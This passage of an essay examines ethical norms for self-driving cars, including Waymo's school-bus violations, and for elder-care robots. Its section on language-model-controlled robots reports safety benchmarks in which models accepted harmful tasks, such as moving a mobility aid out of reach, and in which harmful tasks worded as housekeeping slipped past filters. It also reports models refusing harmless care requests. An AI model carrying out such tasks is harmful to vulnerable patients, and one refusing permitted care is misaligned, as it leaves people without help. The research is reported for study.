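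The German rules also leave it unclear whether a car may choose path A. Adding up the risks to a cyclist and a passenger could count as reducing injuries in general, which the Commission might allow, or as offsetting one person against another, which it prohibited. The distinction may depend on whether there is already a victim, and there is none when the car chooses its path. Another German rule forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who don't. It clearly protects a pedestrian on the pavement, but perhaps not a cyclist in the road, who creates some risk, though far less than a car does.

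A car can take extra care around children without breaking the ban on distinguishing by age. A child is more likely than an adult to run into the road, which makes a collision more probable, so the car should slow down. For unavoidable crashes, the Commission ruled out using age to weigh the harm, such as by valuing a child's injury more than an adult's.

None of the three documents gives a number for how much danger to a cyclist is acceptable to save a passenger ten seconds. In *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021) compile a long list of ethical requirements from the literature and advise engineers to put safety first. That doesn't help with the cyclist, because each path is safer for someone. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest that countries or even individual users might want different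 weights. A country could legitimately choose its own, but a passenger who chose them would be deciding how much danger a cyclist has to accept.

### Nineteen stopped school buses

These arguments about fair shares of risk depend on a car obeying the norms its makers choose. School bus laws are a good test of whether it will. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software following school bus* notes that all 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. This rule is uncontroversial, and a car can follow it without weighing anyone's risk.

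On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety driver approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near students getting off. The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing media reports. NHTSA considered other such incidents very likely, because Waymo's fleet was then driving about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

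Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to assure it that software updates were in place. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

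Waymo explained the fault in a recall report filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. When a car that had stopped for a school bus calculated that it was blocking the bus, it "reasoned that it should proceed", in Waymo's words. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour and no collisions.

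Both norms are sensible. A driver who is blocking a bus from pulling out should move, and a driver facing a bus with its stop arm out should stay put. The engineers had specified the relation between these norms badly. In the language of rulebooks, keeping out of the way outranked staying put. Waymo remedied this by stopping the software from giving priority to keeping out of the way.

The cars already had features for giving way to priority vehicles, but they began passing school buses only after a release of 20 August changed another part of the software, which predicted what other vehicles intended to do. After that change, the software wrongly classified the cars as being in the way. A developer who tests norms only after rewriting the rules would miss this kind of failure. Every update to prediction or perception calls for repeating the same tests, including one with a stopped school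 bus.

Waymo installed the new software between 5 and 17 November, and on 2 December its safety board decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told KSAT that the company believed the update had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. CBS News reported that the Austin district had by then recorded a twentieth violation, which happened after the update.

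### The wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who answers a vehicle's queries but does not drive it, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

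Waymo's car followed the norm until a person told it that the norm didn't apply. The handover to a person, which is supposed to compensate for the software's uncertainty, introduced the error, so changing the priority of two rules could not have prevented it.

Better training might help, but the design also treated two very different mistakes as equal. If the assistant wrongly says that a bus is loading children, the car waits for a minute, but if the assistant wrongly says that it isn't, the car may drive on while a child is crossing. A safer procedure would let the car stay stopped on the basis of one person's answer but require stronger evidence before it moved, such as a second assistant agreeing or the car detecting that the stop arm had folded away. This would sometimes delay traffic behind the car, which seems acceptable around school buses.

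Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger vehicles driven by people. One of them followed the Waymo car past the bus, so a bad example from an automated car may also affect other drivers.

Waymo can therefore argue that its cars should be judged against how people really behave, and its safety board did look at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per hundred encounters with a stopped bus, which Waymo's recall report doesn't give for its cars or for people. The comparison also leaves out that a careless driver's mistake is confined to one car, whereas in autumn 2025 the same defect was present in every car that Waymo recalled.

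One update can reach every car that shares a defect, but the record so far of curing defects this way is disappointing. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that on 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. NHTSA also wants to find out what caused them.

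Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but schools close for part of that period, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and acts on it. In the first event in Waymo's recall report, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then drove on. Waymo received no citation for this event, which it found by monitoring its fleet.

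Problems similar to those with school buses have arisen with flooded roads and closed construction zones, where ethicists would agree on what a car should do. In May 2026 Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 driving systems because they might enter a closed motorway construction zone and keep going at speed. NHTSA (2026) recorded that the remedy was still under development.

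### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that she got out of a car in a queue and went quickly into the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 miles an hour and braked before it hit her. She reported minor injuries.

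The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but the car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. The distance doesn't establish that, because a car leaving the slower zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within about 20 feet by accelerating gently.

The Waymo car that struck a child near a school may have been driving too fast for the conditions, even if it obeyed the speed limit. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time. A good driver might have slowed to a crawl beside a line of cars that children were getting out of.

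University of San Francisco academic Riggs defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymo's cars follow the rules people give them, including speed limits that many human drivers ignore near schools, and that a faster collision would have been much worse. Physics supports his last point, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. A car travelling at the legal limit of 25 miles an hour would have carried more than twice as much energy before braking as the Waymo did. But at 10 miles an hour, the Waymo would have carried about a third of the energy it did, and might have stopped in time.

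The school-bus cases and the collision call for different remedies. Engineers knew what a car should do at a stopped school bus but failed to make it do so. The law sets a maximum speed near a school at half past eight and leaves the rest to the driver's judgement. Engineers have to express that judgement in numbers for the software, such as how fast a car may pass a parked vehicle that could hide a child. Driving examiners and road-safety researchers could supply these numbers better than ethicists.

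### Fewer crashes

Waymo has a much better record on avoiding crashes than on stopping for school buses. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo's later figures, which have not been peer-reviewed, are similar. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the company's claim of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

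Waymo had a stake in all these results. Peer review can catch errors of method, but reviewers don't usually check the crash counts. NPR mentions two independent analyses, by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI*, that support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The differences are also so large that a moderate bias in choosing the human comparison would not reverse them.

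The cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still break a rule that protects children. The school-bus violations don't appear in the crash figures because nobody was hit, but they are a warning that a child could be. A regulator who waited for the harm to appear in injury statistics would act only after a child was hurt.

The good crash record affects what a regulator should do about the violations. The Austin district's request would have taken Waymo's cars off the road for more than eight hours on a school day. If human drivers had replaced them, injuries might have risen, since people crash more often and also illegally pass stopped school buses. Keeping the cars off school routes during those hours would have protected the students while letting the cars drive elsewhere. This restriction, known as a narrower operational design domain, would have lasted until someone had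 shown that the repair worked.

### What norms for driving must cover

A set of expert-derived norms for automated cars would have to settle the following matters, with engineers estimating the risks and a legislature or regulator approving the limits:

- **Whose risk counts.** The calculation should include everyone whom a manoeuvre endangers, including oncoming drivers. A child's age may change the prediction of what she will do, but not the value of an injury to her.
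- **How to share risk.** The norm must choose between the lowest total, equal shares and protection for whoever faces the greatest risk, or publish the weights that combine them. It also needs a ceiling on what any one person outside the car may bear.
- **The price of a saved second.** Someone has to state how much danger to others a shorter journey can justify, and passengers should not be able to change the figure.
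- **Fear and surprise.** Passing distances should allow for whether the other person has seen the car, as well as for the chance of hitting them.
- **Fault.** If a car gives less weight to people who break the rules, the norm must limit the discount and make sure that the car never gains by endangering them.
- **Which rule gives way.** Rules that protect children need a stated place above rules that keep traffic moving, and developers should test the order again after every software update.
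- **Speeds below the limit.** Cars need maximum speeds for places where parked vehicles hide the pavement, with lower ones near schools at the start and end of the day.
- **Remote assistance.** The norm should list the questions a car may ask, what it does while it waits, and how much confirmation it needs before acting on an answer that removes a protection.
- **Unavoidable crashes.** Cars should damage property before injuring people and ignore personal features. The developer should publish what the car does when every remaining path would injure someone.
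- **Withdrawal from service.** Regulators need violations counted per encounter, a rate at which the company must stop driving in the affected places, and a check by someone outside the company before it starts again.

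## Elder care: refusal, monitoring and companionship

A care robot can assist the same woman for ten years, whereas a car may encounter a particular cyclist only once. Over those years, her health, wishes and ability to make decisions can all change. A medication reminder setting that suited her at 76 may annoy her at 78, after she has decided to take fewer pills, and endanger her at 84, when she no longer remembers what the pills are for.

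An older woman and the people around her may want different things from a care robot. Her daughter may want to hear about every missed dose, while her nurses want few false alarms. The insurer or local authority that pays for the robot may mainly want to postpone her move to a nursing home. *Care Monitoring and Companionship* (Jenkins and Draper, 2015) describes such tensions between older people, their professional carers, and the friends and relatives who help them. Researchers disagree most about when a robot may override or report a refusal, and about whether a robot companion benefits a lonely person or deceives her.

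### From a missed pill to a call to the nurse

The Andersons built their first ethical robot to handle patients who refuse medication. *Robot Be Good*, their article in Scientific American, describes how the robot balances three duties: preventing the harm of a missed dose, securing the benefit of a taken one, and respecting the patient's autonomy. They assume that the patient is a competent adult. The robot violates her autonomy if it reminds her too often or reports her refusal too soon.

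An overseer, usually a doctor, enters five facts about each medicine: when the patient should take it, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm takes to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how long before that good is lost. The robot uses these to update its scores on the duties as time passes. It reminds the patient when its principle ranks reminding above staying silent. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

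A simplified version, in which each level rises in a straight line until it reaches its maximum, shows how this works:

h(t) = H × t / T and b(t) = G × t / S

Here t is the number of hours since the dose was due, H is the maximum harm, which takes T hours to develop, and G is the maximum benefit, which is lost after S hours. Suppose every dose is due at noon. The robot gives a second reminder when the harm reaches 1 or the lost benefit reaches 2, and notifies the overseer when the harm reaches 2 or the lost benefit reaches 3. All these figures are invented.

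| Medicine | Maximum harm | Maximum benefit | Second reminder | Overseer notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drug | 4, after 8 hours | 2, lost after 8 hours | 2 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
| Painkiller | 0 | 3, lost after 6 hours | 4 p.m. | 6 p.m. |
| Vitamin | 0 | 1, lost after 24 hours | Never | Never |

This improves on a fixed limit of one reminder because the robot leaves the patient alone about the vitamin and gives her two hours to change her mind about the heart drug.

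The painkiller is a less convincing case. A woman who prefers a clear head to pain relief has already weighed the benefit, and she was entitled to give it up. The program treats lost benefit as a reason to report her, but often it only means that she and her doctor want different things. The five inputs also leave out why she refused. If the pill makes her dizzy, her doctor needs to know about the dizziness more than the missed dose, and the robot could ask her for her reason.

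Whoever enters the numbers has a lot of power over when the robot acts. If a doctor doubles the maximum harm entered for missing the heart drug, the robot reminds the patient after one hour and reports her after two. A doctor who expects to be blamed for a missed dose but not for an irritated patient has a reason to enter a high figure.

The Andersons' program derived from its training cases the principle that a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. This is in tension with the assumption that she is competent and so entitled to refuse. The Andersons would reply that asking again is only a minor violation of autonomy, and that they never let the machine force anyone to take a pill. Asking once more is a minor violation, but a machine that asks every hour can wear a person down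 without using force.

Their earlier program, which gave nurses medical advice, dealt with refusal differently. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save his life. The program advised the nurse to try again, on the grounds that a patient who may not foresee the consequences has not made a fully autonomous decision. The nurse could ignore the advice, and nobody tested the program with patients. This reasoning is risky if a machine applies it by itself, because almost any dangerous refusal could count as evidence that the patient hasn't understood. A nurse can check whether the patient understands by asking him what he thinks will happen.

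In the Andersons' later robot, notifying the overseer counts as more intrusive than warning the patient. A table of actions in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives notifying −2 on respect for autonomy and warning −1. Many people would agree with that ranking, especially if the overseer were a relative. But someone in a nursing home might prefer one quiet message to the nurse over an afternoon of warnings. The ranking depends on who receives the message and how the patient feels about that person, which a single score can't capture.

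### When the patient has dementia

A robot cannot safely assume that every older person is competent. Mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond what is normal with age, affects nearly 22% of Americans aged 65 and over, according to Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*. Many people with the condition can still make most of their own decisions, so assuming they are incompetent would be just as wrong.

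Many countries avoid this choice in their laws by judging a person's capacity separately for each decision. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person has capacity to make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate her decision. An unwise decision doesn't prove that she lacks capacity. She may be able to choose her lunch but not to judge the risk of stopping a heart drug, or she may be able to judge that risk in the morning but not in the evening.

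Suppose a man with moderate Alzheimer's disease refuses his heart drug at noon because he believes he took it at breakfast. The schedule in the table has the robot remind him again at two and notify someone at four. He may have forgotten the first reminder by two, in which case the second won't feel like pressure. But he may also be right that he took the drug. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), which simulates the medication dilemma, assumes that the robot can tell with good accuracy whether a resident has taken a medicine. In a real care home, a visitor might block the camera's view. If the robot missed the first dose and then persuaded him to take another, he would get a double dose.

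The robot should therefore alert a nurse sooner and persuade less. If the robot has made a mistake, this man might not notice it, though a healthy patient probably would. The nurse can check the medicine box, find out what he understands, and decide whether to offer the pill again. The nurse or doctor should judge his capacity, since a robot that did so would be deciding whether his refusal counted.

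The problem is harder if he says every day for a month that he is tired of pills, although he took them carefully all his life. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the wishes a person formed while competent should generally govern his care after he loses capacity. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that this can sacrifice the interests of the person as he is now to values he no longer holds. Engineers can't settle this disagreement by choosing a threshold, but the robot can still help the people who must decide. For example, it could record that he refuses the pill at noon but usually accepts it with breakfast, in which case moving the dose might make the dispute unnecessary.

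### Letting the user set the weights

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn raises three objections to the Andersons' approach in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot* (2019). First, she argues that they should not have relied on ethicists, who disagree too much to serve as experts, because decisions about care should be justified to the people they affect. Second, three duties are too few, because they leave out privacy, dignity and bodily integrity, and do not separate physical health from mental well-being. Third, the resulting principle is rigid, so two residents with very different values would receive the same treatment.

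She proposes building a robot that adapts to its user in four steps:

1. Researchers interview older people, relatives and carers to find out which values matter in care.
2. They turn these values into scenarios in which the values conflict, such as how soon the robot should intervene when someone hasn't moved.
3. Programmers write software that can represent a user's ranking of the values and act on it.
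4. The robot presents the scenarios to its user, builds a profile from her choices, and keeps adjusting it as she comments on its behaviour.

A user who fears lying injured on the floor would get an earlier check than one who hates interruptions. In the heart drug example, a user who ranked autonomy highly might raise the threshold for notifying the overseer from 2 to 3, which would delay the message from four o'clock to six.

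Misselhorn anticipates the objection that some old people ask for too little because poverty or neglect has led them to believe they don't deserve more. She recommends discussing such answers with them instead of letting experts overrule them. Her basic list of values comes partly from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's account of the capabilities every person needs to live well, so health stays on the list even if a user feels worthless and ranks it low.

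A robot that keeps learning could also misjudge a person's values. If it nags a woman until she takes her pill, it may infer from her acceptance that she values her health above being left alone, and nag her sooner the next day. A designer could prevent this by having the robot learn only from what she says in calm moments, and by showing her its profile of her values so that she can correct it. The profile also needs a date, because a five-year-old ranking of her values is weak evidence of what she wants if she has since had a stroke.

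Older people's views support Misselhorn on most points. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings* (2025) asked care-home residents and other groups involved in their care about a robot that invites residents to therapy sessions. All the groups thought the resident's autonomy should take priority over care, but every group except the residents stressed that the robot should try to motivate a reluctant resident before accepting her refusal. The residents wanted a say in which of the robot's services they would use. If the designers had consulted only professionals, they would probably have built a robot that pushed residents harder to attend.

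The same study found that safety sometimes came before autonomy, so a profile should not decide everything. This makes the disagreement with the Andersons smaller than it first appears. Clinicians could set the latest safe time for reporting a missed heart drug, say five o'clock, and the user could choose any earlier time. She could also turn off messages about vitamins. If a competent patient wanted no message even about the heart drug, her doctor should discuss this with her and agree on a plan before she receives a robot with that setting.

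### Starting from the practice of care

Van Wynsberghe, who opposed selling machines that make moral decisions, has a method for designing care robots that don't make such decisions. In *Designing Robots for Care* (2013), she asks designers to study five things before they choose a technology: the place, the task, the people involved, the type of robot, and how the task expresses the moral elements of care. She takes these elements from the political theorist Joan Tronto: attentiveness to a need, responsibility for meeting it, competence in doing so, and responsiveness, which concerns how the person receives the care.

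One of her examples is lifting a patient out of bed. A robot can lift the patient by itself, or a nurse can wear a powered frame that makes her strong enough to do it. Both methods protect the nurse's back. With the frame, the nurse still touches the patient, looks at him and notices if he is afraid. An engineer who defined the task as moving 70 kilograms from a bed to a chair would have no reason to prefer the frame.

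A designer who applied the method to the pill case would watch what nurses do when they bring medicine round. A nurse may notice swollen ankles or an untouched breakfast, and some residents have their longest conversation of the morning with her. A robot that delivered every pill on time would end those visits unless the home replaced them. Neither the Andersons' duties nor a user's profile would account for this loss, because both apply only after someone has decided that the robot should do the reminding.

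The method is weaker at settling conflicts. A nurse with thirty residents can't be attentive to all of them, and van Wynsberghe's list doesn't determine whether a mediocre robot is better than a nurse who arrives two hours late. The method is most useful for deciding which tasks to give a robot. Clinicians and users can then set the thresholds for those tasks.

### Monitoring and alarms

A robot can report a refusal only if it watches for one, and the cameras and microphones it uses also record everything else. The table-top companion ElliQ keeps track of its users' medicines. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) reports that ElliQ can notify a caregiver if a user isn't feeling well, but cannot access or manage her financial data even if she asks it to. That limit protects users from fraud with little loss of convenience, and the software doesn't have to judge whether a request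 is sincere.

Alerts about falls seem easier to justify, but they are hard to set well. Suppose a resident has a serious fall on one day in 300. Her robot detects 95% of such falls, and on 5% of other days it mistakes a long nap or a bath for a fall. Over 300 days the staff will receive about 15 false alarms and one real one, so only about 6% of the alerts will be real. Tired staff will start to respond more slowly.

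If the robot waited longer before raising the alarm, there would be fewer false alarms, but an injured woman would be left on the floor for longer. The robot could first ask aloud whether she is all right and call for help only if she doesn't answer. This takes a few seconds and lets her cancel the alarm herself. For someone who can't hear well or is easily frightened by voices, the home would need another method, such as a pressure sensor in the mattress.

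Who receives an alert matters as much as when it is sent. A nurse responsible for a woman's treatment has a good reason to know that she has stopped taking a heart drug. Her daughter may have no such reason, and the woman may not want her to know. An insurer that learned of the missed doses could use that information against her. A robot therefore shouldn't send the same report to everyone connected to its app. A competent user should choose the recipients, and her consent to a fall detector shouldn't count as consent to let her family watch her daily routine.

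### Whether a robot companion deceives

Robert Sparrow began the argument about deception in 2002 with an article on robot dogs. He argued that people can benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is. He thought we have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that manufacturers do wrong when they encourage us to violate it. The debate has since grown. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025), a systematic review, cites more than 190 works.

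In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Sparrow and Linda Sparrow extended the argument to elder care. A robot can't care about anybody, so in their view a robot that replaces human company takes away something people need and offers an imitation. They even worried about cleaning robots, because the cleaner may be one of the few people an isolated woman talks to in a week.

Amanda and Noel Sharkey, in *Granny and the Robots* (2012), were more open to possible benefits and thought well-designed robots could make older people more independent. They also listed six concerns: less human contact, a feeling of being treated as an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception and infantilisation, and how much control an older person should have over a robot. In a later article they argued that a robot can deceive someone without anyone intending it, and that the deception is wrong because of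 the harm that follows, such as trusting a machine to understand things it can't.

One reply is that most users aren't deceived. A woman who talks to a robot seal may know that it runs on a battery, just as a reader who cries over a novel knows that the heroine isn't real. This reply is convincing for many users, but not for someone with advanced dementia who thinks the seal is alive. Even people without dementia may half believe that a robot is alive. One care-home resident in the 2025 study of values didn't want to "burden" the robot. Her worry rests on a mistake about what a robot can feel, and it might stop her asking for help.

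Others accept that deception occurs but deny that it is always wrong. Andreas Matthias, who described the responsibility gap, argued in *Robot Lies in Health Care* (2015) that deceiving a patient can be permissible under conditions that protect her trust and autonomy. Nurses sometimes let a distressed woman with dementia believe that her late husband is at work, because correcting her would make her grieve again each time. If that is kind, it is hard to see why it would be cruel to let her stroke a robot seal that she believes is alive.

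John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot may give a false impression of the outside world, suggest that it has a feeling or ability it lacks, or conceal an ability it has. Danaher considers concealment the most serious. A robot seal that seems pleased to be stroked gives a false impression of its feelings, but this may do the user little harm. A robot that turns its head away while its camera keeps recording invades her privacy by leading her to believe she is not being watched.

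Danaher's distinction is more useful for writing norms than a general ban on lifelike robots. Sparrow is right that accuracy matters, but a slight duty to see the world accurately seems a poor reason to take a comforting object from a frightened person. The loss of human contact is a much stronger objection, and it would apply even if every user understood what the robot was. A robot may also be manipulating a user rather than comforting her when it says it will be sad if she doesn't take her pill, because it is trying to change her decision by claiming a feeling it doesn't have.

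### What trials and care homes have found

The best-known trial tested PARO, a furry robot seal from Japan. According to the Prindle Institute, stroking PARO reinforces whatever it did just before, so it learns to behave in ways its user finds soothing. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. The second group spent the same time with a PARO whose robotic features were switched off, and the third received their usual care.

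In video recordings, residents with the working PARO showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who received usual care, but a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. Residents looked and talked more with the working robot than with the switched-off version, but Moyle and colleagues concluded that PARO was no better than a plush toy at improving mood or agitation.

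This weakens the case for PARO more than the case against it. If a toy that does nothing calms people about as well, a care home could avoid some of the deception and most of the cost by using the toy. The toy might also deceive some residents, but it isn't designed to respond as if it loved them. PARO's extra engagement may still be worth paying for when residents are withdrawn and rarely speak. A 2019 review by Lihui Pu and colleagues pooled randomised trials of social robots for older adults and found no statistically significant effect on agitation, anxiety or quality of life, although individual trials had reported benefits.

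New York State's Office for the Aging has distributed ElliQ, a talking robot, to hundreds of older people, and in 2023 it reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among them. That figure calls for caution because it is based on users' own reports, and people who dislike the robot tend to return it. Some users probably did feel much less lonely, but without a comparison group, the effect of the robot can't be separated from the effect of a state agency taking an interest in them.

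Two studies of Japanese care homes reached different conclusions about how robots affect staff. The anthropologist James Wright spent months in a home that was trying out a lifting robot, the robotic seal PARO and the humanoid robot Pepper. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he reports that the machines tended to create work for staff. They soon gave up the lifting robot because wheeling it from room to room took too long. They also had to watch how residents used PARO, and one resident became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it.

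In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2025) used survey data from many Japanese homes and found that those that adopted robots employed more care workers, kept them longer, used restraints less and had fewer pressure sores. The link with employment was strongest for monitoring robots. Better-run homes may be quicker to buy robots, so the robots didn't necessarily cause all of these differences. The two studies are compatible because a sensor can save labour by sparing night nurses unnecessary visits, while a companion robot can add work if residents fight over it or can't sleep without it.

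These findings weaken the Sparrows' prediction that robots will inevitably replace people. Lee and colleagues found that staff moved some of their time to tasks that need a human touch. But whether this happens depends on the manager, and a home under financial pressure could use the time saved to cut a night shift instead.

### Robots that accept any instruction

Earlier care robots chose from a few fixed actions. Researchers are now connecting robots to language models so that people can ask in ordinary words for anything, including things the designers never thought of. This makes a robot far more useful to someone who can't operate a menu.

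In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots from December 2023 to judge whether tasks were acceptable for a robot they controlled. Of the 31 harmful tasks on the list, HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. All four judged it acceptable to move a disabled person's mobility aid out of reach without permission.

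In elder care, a harmful request may come from someone who means well. A son who fears that his mother will fall at night might ask the robot to put her walking frame in the corner until morning. That would confine her to bed, which many care laws treat as restraint. The wording of a request also mattered. All four models rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but two accepted an instruction to photograph the shower room every 15 minutes. A safety filter that looks for harmful words will miss a harmful task described as housekeeping.

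The researchers ran each test once, and the models are now very old. They also judged a system unsafe after a single failure, which is a severe standard for a chatbot but reasonable for a machine that can take away someone's walking frame. Azeem told PsyPost, in *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior*, that AI systems directing robots among vulnerable people should meet standards at least as high as those for a new medical device or drug.

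Newer models do better, though not well enough. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 models, released up to April 2026, as controllers of a robot in a simulated patient room. The models received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm, give one patient another's medicine, or show a patient's health records on the television. On average, they violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases. The median was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models that anyone can download. A care-robot company might prefer the downloadable models because they are cheap and can run without sending data elsewhere.

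Individual models ranged from 6.3% to 98.1%. Extra training on medical text gave no significant overall benefit, and among the worst 17 models, a reminder to behave responsibly lowered the average only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With that reminder, one small medical model also refused 96.3% of harmless requests. In a care robot, such refusals could leave a thirsty patient without water. Some of the better models were overcautious too. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, refused about a third of the harmless requests.

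Another language model judged the answers, although the two researchers checked 45 of them and found its scores consistent with their own. The experiment also tested only plans, not a physical robot. Some of the instructions would be harmful or correct depending on who gave them. One asks the robot to increase the oxygen from a life-support machine immediately, which could be a nurse's urgent order or a visitor's dangerous guess. The robot can't choose well without knowing who is speaking and what that person is allowed to decide.

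In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the Andersons discuss a patient who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. They say that if his doctor has told the robot to contact her when he drinks heavily, because it could mean depression or interfere with his medicines, the robot should contact her and refuse the wine. But a doctor can't normally stop a competent man from drinking in his own home. If he needs the robot to pour, her instruction gives her that power. This would be legitimate if he had agreed to the arrangement while sober and could cancel it while sober.

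*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), an entry in a robotics competition, considers a similar request, in which a care-home resident asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes. It cites Robin Murphy and David Woods's revision of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, under which a robot must respond to people according to their roles. The entry itself recommends that a robot that disobeys explain why and suggest an alternative if it can. An explanation at least lets the resident take the dispute to a person. It also reveals bad reasons, such as a house rule that the manager made up to save time.

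### What expert bodies have written

The German Ethics Council's opinion *Robotics for Good Care* (2020) is the fullest statement by a national body. The Council welcomes robots that support good care but insists that they supplement human care rather than replace it. It opposes using them against the will of care recipients or carers, or purely to make care more efficient. These limits are sound, but a robot that saves a nurse an hour may serve both efficiency and good care. Whether it does depends on how the care provider uses that hour, so an inspector would have to check staffing after the robot arrived.

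Product standards deal with narrower questions of safety and performance. ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization first published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots. It covers hazards such as collisions, unstable loads and wrong decisions by the robot. IEC 63310, a 2025 standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, sets performance criteria for robots that help people live at home, such as by monitoring their health and contacting family. Such standards can establish that a robot detects a woman's fall and sends a message to her son, but they are less suited to deciding whether she wanted him to receive it.

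*Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) presents a broader list of values, drawn from a review of 43 publications and then checked by two focus groups of ethics experts. The initial list usefully puts benefits beside the corresponding dangers. A robot can provide company or reduce contact with people, and can make someone independent of carers or dependent on the machine. The list doesn't rank these values, and the publications all came from researchers working in North America or Western Europe. Families elsewhere may have different expectations about whether a daughter should know what her mother's doctor knows.

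### What norms for care must cover

Experts can set the outer limits for a care robot, but many of the choices within those limits belong to the person who lives with it. The robot's norms must specify both the rules and who may change them.

| Matter | What the norm must settle | Who should have the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and its loss | How the person agrees to the robot, how often staff ask her again, and what changes if she can no longer decide | The person while she has capacity; afterwards her legal representative, guided by her earlier wishes and how she reacts now |
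| Refusal | How many reminders the robot gives for each medicine, and a ban on guilt, threats and pretended feelings | The person, for risks to herself that she understands |
| Thresholds for alerting | How long the robot waits after a missed dose or a period without movement, and how many false alarms are acceptable | Clinicians for the outer limits; the person within them |
| Privacy | What the robot records, how long it keeps the data, and separate permission for nurses, relatives and payers | The person, with no access for payers as a condition of care |
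| Honesty | Truthful answers about being a machine, recording and reporting, and no concealed sensors | Regulators, with no exceptions for families or manufacturers |
| Dependence | Which signs of attachment staff watch for, and what happens if the robot breaks or the company closes | Care staff, together with the person |
| Loss of human contact | How much time with people the robot may not replace, and how inspectors check it | Regulators, after consulting residents |
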